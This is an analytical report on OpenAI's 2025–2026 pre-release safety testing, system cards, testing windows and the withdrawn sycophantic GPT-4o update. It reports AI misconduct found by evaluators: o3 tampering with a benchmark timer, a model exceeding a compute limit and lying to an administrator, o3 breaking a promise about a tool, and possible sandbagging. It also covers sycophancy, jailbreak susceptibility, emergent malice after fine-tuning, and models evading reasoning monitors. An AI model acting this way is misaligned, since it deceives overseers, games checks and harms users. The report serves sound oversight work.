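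METR also found that in roughly 1% of all attempts, o3 tried to get a high score by cheating rather than doing the task as intended. One task was to make a program for graphics chips run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for instance by replacing the timer with one that always recorded a tiny running time. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so it did not raise o3's time horizon.

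This behaviour raised the possibility that a model would also hide its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that it might not be visible there. To detect it reliably, testers would probably need to analyse the model's internal reasoning. METR did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but its report described the testing time as relatively short. It had run the models only in simple agent set-ups (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step), and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

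Apollo Research tested the models for scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deceiving the people they work for. It gave them a goal and strongly nudged them to follow it. They schemed less than o1 had, but they sometimes deceived people in tasks that resembled ordinary work. In one scenario, a model had 100 credits of computing time for an urgent job and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the original limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms, such as when a model misleads a user about its mistake and leaves faulty code behind.

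The security company Pattern Labs found that o3 could solve 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The American and British institutes also had early access.

None of these outside testers found a reason to stop the release. Their findings agree with OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was below the danger thresholds, though they might have found more with more time.

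### Whether outside access had shrunk

METR's access is the best available check on the claim that testers had less time than before, because OpenAI reported that access for several models in a row. METR also had no financial reason to flatter OpenAI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models.

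| Model | Release | METR's access before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 26 August to 9 September | An early version, then o1-preview from 3 September |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints |

METR's testing time did not shrink with o3. It had about as long as for o1-preview and twice as long as for GPT-4.5, and it had tested GPT-4o only after the release. The o1-preview window was two weeks, but METR had the later version for only the last six days.

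GPT-4.5 is the only case in which METR's testing time clearly fell, and it came a month after DeepSeek-R1. But OpenAI had an argument for testing GPT-4.5 less, because it did not consider it a frontier model. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on most of the tests for dangerous abilities, and METR's quick experiments also placed its performance between GPT-4o and o1.

These figures are consistent with the Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week. METR may have been given more time than others, or the complaints may have come mostly from OpenAI's own staff. But the figures suggest that the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4 makes the decline look more recent than it was. Testing windows of one or two weeks were already normal for METR in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1.

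### What testers miss in a short window

The usual worry about a short testing window is that testers will fail to bring out what a model can do and conclude that it is weaker than it is. This nearly happened with o1-preview. METR first ran the model in a basic agent set-up, where it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and performed worse than models already on the market. METR then adapted the set-up, for example by letting the model choose among several next steps, and o1-preview caught up with the best public model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

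Even then, many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought that only a small proportion reflected real limits of the model, and that modest fine-tuning or more computing power would improve the results further. When its access ended, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. A developer needs that limit to rule out a danger, because a typical score does not show the most that the model can do.

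METR had even less opportunity to adapt its methods to GPT-4.5, and used a set-up it had optimised for o1, a different kind of model. The results agreed with OpenAI's internal scores, so they were probably about right, but METR could make this comparison only because OpenAI had shared those scores.

Short access also limits how many times testers can repeat a task. In the graphics-chip task, o3 tampered with the scoring in 21% of 24 runs. Assuming the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 42%. The same share in 240 runs would have narrowed that range to about 16% to 27%. A short test period also leaves less time to rerun tests affected by technical faults. During the o1-preview tests, the speed of METR's access to the models made its comparison on AI research tasks imprecise, and a tester with more time could have run those tasks again.

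Short testing periods make new kinds of tests the hardest to develop. For o3, OpenAI could use simulated networks it had prepared for testing, but testers who first get access to a model two weeks before release can hardly build something similar for it.

Short testing windows can still produce important results. METR discovered o3's tampering within 15 days, and Apollo found clear cases of deception. OpenAI published both findings at launch. But a short window cannot provide good evidence that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI's conclusion about the High threshold was a claim of that kind.

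### Twenty business days, and the complaints of 2026

One standard for judging these testing windows is the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice recommends for outside testers. The code came out in July 2025, so OpenAI cannot have broken it with o3. To meet the standard, OpenAI would have had to give outside testers access by 19 March. METR's 15 days fell short of it, since they amount to about 11 business days if OpenAI counted weekends and 15 if it did not.

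Charnock and colleagues consider 20 business days part of the minimum level of access, suitable for small updates and low-risk models. As of January 2026, they knew of no company that had given outside testers more. By this measure, OpenAI gave METR too little time, as was usual in the industry. In the month after o3's release, Anthropic gave outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 one week.

Giving testers more time can worsen the other problem critics raised, that tests are run on checkpoints instead of the final model, because a model usually keeps changing during a long test. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would help. OpenAI did something like this with its own automated tests of o3, but it mentions no such final round in its account of METR's work.

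The quality of outside access improved for a while. According to OpenAI's account of external testing, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 it arranged outside tests of the model's autonomy, deception, hacking and laboratory planning, and gave testers early checkpoints. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities, a question it had been unable to settle for o3. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Such information can partly make up for a short testing window, because testers spend less time working out what they are looking at.

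Complaints about testing time resurfaced in July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they had far less time with new models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often had to share a single connection to the model that limited how many requests they could make, so a tester with a week of access might not be able to use the whole week. If the complaints are accurate, the progress of 2025 did not last, but they are anonymous, like most of those in the Financial Times, and they concern several companies.

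More time would not solve every problem the testers described. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would require his company to buy details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Models had also become better at cheating and at recognising tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows and limited access to the fact that companies take part voluntarily. He said companies let testers in as a favour, and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who depend on a company for future access may hesitate to criticise it, so some short testing windows may go unreported.

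Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wanted outside testing to begin during training instead of shortly before release. He argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm while the company was still training or testing it. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. METR made a related point in its work on both GPT-4.5 and o3, that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only limited assurances about its safety, however long they have.

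## GPT-4.1 and Deep Research: OpenAI launches without a system card

OpenAI published a detailed system card with o3, but in the preceding eleven weeks it had launched two products without one. It published the card for Deep Research 23 days after launch. It never published one for GPT-4.1, which is the more important case because OpenAI defended the omission on principle.

### Deep Research: a card after 23 days

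OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025, 13 days after DeepSeek released R1. The ChatGPT tool, which ran on an early version of o3, searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported that the model correctly answered 26.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 13.0% and DeepSeek-R1 9.4%, but neither had web access.

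At first only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use Deep Research. The announcement gave no results from tests for dangerous abilities. In a note added a day later, OpenAI said that it had tested the model before launch and rated it medium risk, and that it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users", who paid $20 a month. The note appears in a copy of the page printed on 21 February, four days before OpenAI opened Deep Research to Plus users and published the card.

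OpenAI called the launch to Pro users a "limited release", much as Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" the following month. However, the limit was the subscription price, and OpenAI did not vet subscribers. On 5 February it extended access to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

The note of 3 February had mentioned only the medium rating, without a breakdown by type of risk, so the public lacked some important information for those 23 days. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) disclosed that the model was the company's first to reach medium risk in cybersecurity. It also contains the warning about novices and biological threats that OpenAI repeated in April for o3. OpenAI wrote in the card that informing the world about the model's improved hacking abilities was a necessary part of preparing for more dangerous models.

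Outsiders also needed the card to interpret the scores. With web access and 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, Deep Research solved 70% of the professional-level ones, against 47% without web access. OpenAI found that the model had often looked up published solutions to the same exercises, and once the company removed those attempts, browsing made no significant difference.

The card also covers risks specific to a research tool. Deep Research could gather scattered facts about a private person into a profile, so OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for such profiles and added a blocklist. On 55 hand-written test cases, the version with these protections followed the company's privacy rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without them.

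The lapse was mainly in reporting. OpenAI says it completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the Pro launch, and nobody has produced evidence against this. But it also used the weeks before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks", so some testing took place while paying customers were already using the product.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

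On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. When TechCrunch asked about the missing system card, spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate one.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. He added that companies' commitments to publish them are voluntary, so each company decides whether and when to do so for a given model. Adler criticized the fact that the public has to depend on OpenAI's discretion, which the company had used to decide both what counts as a frontier model and what it owes the public for other models. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule.

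OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully a month later. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote on X that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model, and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. The safety considerations, "while substantial", were therefore different from those for frontier models. His argument can be set out in four steps:

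1. GPT-4.1 has no new modalities, and people interact with it as they did with earlier models.
2. It is less capable than o3, which has a system card.
3. A model brings serious new risks only through new modalities, new ways of using it or greater capability.
4. GPT-4.1 therefore brings no serious new risks and needs no card of its own.

Heidecke did not state the general claim in step 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

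GPT-4.1 added no new modalities, but it can handle much more text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. Longer inputs can create a safety problem. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a user can weaken a model's refusals by filling a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as considerably better at powering agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision.

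GPT-4.1 was also less capable than o3, and this is the best part of OpenAI's case. It answered 66.3% of a set of very hard science questions, while o1 reached 75.7% and o3-mini 77.2%. Both of those models had system cards, and OpenAI had rated neither of them high risk for biological weapons. A model with a weaker grasp of science is unlikely to have earned that rating. The comparison is less reassuring for software. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming work, and beat every other OpenAI model in the announcement. OpenAI released o3, which scored 69.1%, two days later. When GPT-4.1 launched, outsiders had no card for the finished o3, only the Deep Research card for an early version.

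A model's danger depends partly on how easily a user can get it to misuse the abilities it already has, so the argument is wrong to assume that risk comes only from new abilities or uses. In February, OpenAI had published scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On the hardest of these tests, GPT-4o scored 0.37 out of 1 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.34, while o1, which is better at reasoning than either, scored 0.87. A good safety result for o3 therefore does not show that a less capable model is safe, particularly one that does not reason before it answers.

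OpenAI's card for GPT-4o is weak evidence about GPT-4.1, though the company might instead have relied on it because both models belong to the same line. The card was eight months old, and GPT-4.1 was a large improvement. OpenAI advertised the new model as better "across the board", and it beat a later version of GPT-4o by 21 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, also found the new series smarter and cheaper across the board.

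OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to all developers on the first day, at a price 26% below GPT-4o's for a typical query. Early testers included Thomson Reuters, which tried it in an assistant for lawyers, and the investment firm Carlyle, which used it to extract financial data. Developers like these have to decide which safeguards to add to their own products, and a system card helps them do so. Many users of those products do not know which model the products run on.

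### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

Whether OpenAI broke its commitments by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card depends on the meaning of "significant" and "frontier". GPT-4.1 was behind o1 in science and mathematics, so it probably fell outside the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments do not require a report for each release. The G7 code comes closest to requiring one, but it does not define "significant". OpenAI ended its announcement by describing GPT-4.1 as "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI", which makes it hard to argue that the release was not significant.

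OpenAI also decides for itself which models its Preparedness Framework covers, under both the old version and the one that replaced it the day after the launch. The company probably broke no clear promise, but it departed from its recent practice.

The best evidence for this is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier. The first version of its system card contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". VentureBeat reported that this version leaked before the announcement and that the final card no longer had the line. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert confirms in *GPT-4.5*, published on Interconnects, that the original card had the line and the one linked in the launch post did not. OpenAI did not change its assessment of the risks. The *GPT-4.5 system card* on its website has the same ratings as the first version, medium for weapons and persuasion and low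 for cybersecurity and autonomy.

Nobody outside the company knows why it removed the sentence. But when OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, it still tested it for dangerous abilities, gave METR and Apollo Research access, and published a system card. In April it treated the same description as a reason for not publishing one for GPT-4.1. It also planned to switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, and advised developers to move to GPT-4.1 despite its lack of a system card.

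OpenAI could reasonably have published a short card for GPT-4.1 that gave the results of its standard tests and explained why it had left out the more expensive ones. Heidecke's argument supports publishing a shorter document much better than it supports publishing none.

### What outsiders found in the first weeks

Because OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, the first public information about the model's safety came from outside tests. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated test cases and concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had warned developers that GPT-4.1 takes instructions more literally and needs more explicit ones. SplxAI gave both models the same instructions, so some of the difference could come from instructions that suited the older model. SplxAI then tried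 OpenAI's advice and found that it did not solve the problem and sometimes raised the error rate. SplxAI sells security testing for AI products, so it had an interest in finding faults.

Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, told TechCrunch about a different weakness. His group had earlier found that GPT-4o sometimes behaved maliciously in unrelated conversations after extra training on insecure computer code. After the same training, GPT-4.1 did so at a substantially higher rate and showed new bad behaviour, such as trying to trick a user into sharing a password. Neither model behaved this way when trained on secure code.

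Evans's result does not apply to most users, who never fine-tune a model. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4.1, so the kind of test missing from the o3 system card would have been useful for GPT-4.1.

### May 2025: GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT and the Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI had said GPT-4.1 would be available only in the API. On 14 May, VentureBeat reported, it brought the model to paying ChatGPT users and made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for everyone, including people with free accounts. This weakened any argument that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because its audience was specialist. The company said it had changed its plan because users had asked for the model.

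On the same day, OpenAI opened a website with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) describes four groups of text-only tests, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different people. The table compares the GPT-4.1 scores that VentureBeat reported with the GPT-4o scores in the first GPT-4.5 card. The last column gives the range across OpenAI's models on the hub, from eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025). Higher scores are better throughout.

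| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o (February) | Range on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | How often the model avoids unsafe output when asked for forbidden content | 0.99 | 0.98 | Mostly 0.99 |
| Challenging refusals | The same, with harder requests | 0.86 | 0.83 | – |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that human red-teamers wrote | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90–1.00 |
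| StrongReject | Resistance to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23–0.85 |
| SimpleQA | Correct answers to short factual questions, without web access | 0.40 | – | 0.09–0.59 |
| PersonQA | Correct answers to questions about people, without web access | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.70 |
| System against user | How often the model follows the higher-ranking instruction when the two conflict | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50–0.85 |

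Heidecke had written that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations. The scores mostly support this claim, though OpenAI may have changed the tests or the version of GPT-4o between February and May. The exception is StrongReject, where GPT-4.1 had the lowest score on the hub.

The test counts only the techniques that work best on each request, so a score of 0.23 does not mean that three-quarters of all jailbreaks work. GPT-4o scored 0.37 on this version of the test, but 0.89 in the Deep Research card, where OpenAI averaged over all the techniques. VentureBeat took GPT-4.1's 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks as a sign of robust safety in typical use, which is plausible. But a determined attacker would look for the techniques that work, so the 0.23 is more informative about that threat.

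OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, so readers could follow a model after its launch. If the hub counts as a safety report, GPT-4.1's documentation delay was 30 days. But OpenAI describes it as a snapshot of a subset of its tests, to be read alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments. GPT-4.1 had no system card, and the hub had no tests for hacking, autonomy or help with biological weapons.

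OpenAI says it uses the hub's tests when deciding whether to release a model. It therefore probably had most of these scores by 14 April and could have published them at launch with little extra work.

### The cross-evaluation with Anthropic

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes this as the first time rival AI companies had done so. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products.

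Anthropic used an AI system to play a user who pushed the model being tested towards harmful behaviour over long conversations, adjusting its approach along the way. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse much more readily than o3 or its own Claude models, including with synthesising drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. They often complied after a flimsy excuse or a few repeated requests. The Guardian reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise anthrax.

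This contradicts the idea that o3's safety results could stand in for GPT-4.1's. On most measures, o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, although it was more capable than GPT-4.1. Anthropic also found that GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4 were especially prone to extreme flattery, and even encouraged simulated users who showed signs of delusion.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and designed many of its tests while working on Claude, so the tests may favor its own models. The conversations were artificial, and they show what the model would do under pressure, not how often real users got harmful advice. Anthropic also did not check whether that advice would have worked.

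It is also uncertain how much of this a system card would have disclosed. A card limited to the standard refusal test would have shown a score of 0.99 and missed the problem. But OpenAI already had a more suitable automated test, built for Deep Research from conversations in which its red-teamers had asked for dangerous advice, such as help planning an attack. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4.5 card that GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on this test 46% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for o1. Publishing the same result for GPT-4.1 in April would have shown developers how far they could rely on its refusals. Together with the StrongReject score, it would have given them reasonable warning of the findings Anthropic published four months later.

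### Later cards and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's reporting became more regular after this. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which combines Deep Research with a tool that operates websites, and published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the same day. Some models built for quick, everyday answers now have cards too. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, covers jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads, and simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI has also published unfavourable results about its most capable models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, at least when testers told them to try.

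Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company can no longer decide for itself whether a model counts as frontier. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law would have covered it.

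The first prominent dispute under SB 53 concerned a model that did have a system card. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, meaning the risk that the model itself acts deceptively or against its operators' wishes. The group reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model treated as High in cybersecurity.

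OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. According to its tests and its Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

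As with GPT-4.1, OpenAI interpreted its own terms in a way that reduced what it had to do. But this time it published its rating and the reasons for it on launch day, so the Midas Project could check them against the framework.

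## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattering users

Eleven days after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two explanations, and in the second, longer one it described its tests and launch decision in unusual detail. Willison (2025) criticized the first as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

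### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished on Friday, 25 April, the date usually given for it. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model's replies. When one person claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful", Fortune reported. Another user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said the idea had potential.

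By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman wrote on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI published its first explanation that Tuesday and a longer one on 2 May.

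OpenAI released the update without a safety report. The company publishes system cards for "big new launches" and had expected this change to be fairly subtle. Its Preparedness Framework did not require a report either, because the update brought no unexpectedly large gain in capability. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a subtle change affected many people.

### How training came to reward flattery

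OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to imitate good sample answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

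For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to better ones. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering answer 0.4, while the feedback signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.57 to 0.45. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.48. The two answers tie at 25%, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

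OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI initially assessed that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, had given a simpler cause, too much focus on short-term feedback.

The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could have caused the flattery. In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the prompt only as a quick way to reduce the damage.

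### The tests before launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the update. The results below come from OpenAI's own account, except the safety evaluation result, which comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

| Check | What it covers | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, on prepared sets of prompts | Generally good |
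| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Spot checks by in-house experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |

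None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch mostly concerned deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can harm a user with no bad intentions, for example by encouraging an impulsive decision.

The user trial was badly suited to finding the fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used approval to judge the result. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the trial. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

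Testing for sycophancy was feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test in 2022 and that OpenAI was working on its own. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published guide to how its models should behave, had already listed sycophancy as a fault to avoid. Steven Adler told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

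### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the "subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The most successful version was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily.

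The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, the company's leaders overrode a fairly specific objection. The Times based its account on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

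### What OpenAI promised to change

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- give more weight to spot checks by experts;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
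- check more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. The Safety Evaluations Hub, which it opened twelve days later, had no such test at first, but the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 included results from one. GPT-5 was also less validating than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it safer in conversations about mental health, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long exchange.

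It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now lets concerns about behaviour stop a launch. No such case is publicly known. OpenAI's executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but those employees wanted time to improve the model, and there is no report that they considered it unsafe. Outsiders also cannot verify how much weight OpenAI gives to spot checks.

In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to let them choose between several personalities. ChatGPT offered that choice by November. The company says it also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. But in a December memo about competition from Google, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin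 and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the memo as part of a "code red". A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company had described GG's responses as "more balanced", which was true only in comparison with HH, the withdrawn update.

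GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. When users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision (OpenAI, 2026). It did so partly because it found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted.

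### Too little time or the wrong tests

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the GPT-4o update, and most of them gave reassuring results because they measured the wrong things. Another month of the same checks would probably have led to the same decision. With o3, by contrast, the complaint was that people had too little time to run the tests they thought necessary.

With more time, OpenAI could have finished the sycophancy tests it was developing. A longer trial might also have shown whether people tired of the flattery, since OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But even without the tests or a longer trial, OpenAI could have acted on its own staff's warning by releasing another candidate instead of HH, or by keeping the March version while the team looked into the problem.

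OpenAI does not say how long the spot checks or the user trial lasted, so the conclusion that time pressure played no part is an inference from its silence. Still, the Times does not report that any employee it spoke to complained about a rushed schedule for this update, whereas such complaints were central to the reports on GPT-4o's original launch and on o3.

### The pressure to keep users

OpenAI had reasons to prefer to blame missing tests. A gap in testing sounds like an honest mistake that engineers can repair, while a decision to put growth ahead of a safety warning would damage the company's reputation and could be used against it in court. Still, its account is credible on many points because it includes unflattering details that OpenAI did not have to disclose, such as its experts noticing something odd before launch.

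But it listed "usage patterns" among the things measured without disclosing an important result of the user trial, which was that people came back to HH more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company watches this figure because it shows whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable use of the figure, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

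OpenAI already had some evidence that frequent use was not always a good sign. In autumn 2024 it had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders also received many strange emails from users who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

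Schechner and colleagues, in the Wall Street Journal, traced the problem to how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o from the start. The company used people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but did very well on LM Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two answers. The method also brought what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump" in daily users. Engineers kept using it for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

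These reports suggest that the missing test and the commercial pressure were connected. OpenAI had good measures of whether people liked and used ChatGPT, because its business depended on that, but no comparable measure of whether the model flattered them. The pressure began well before DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and GPT-4o had topped the LM Arena rankings in 2024. Neither newspaper links the April decision to DeepSeek.

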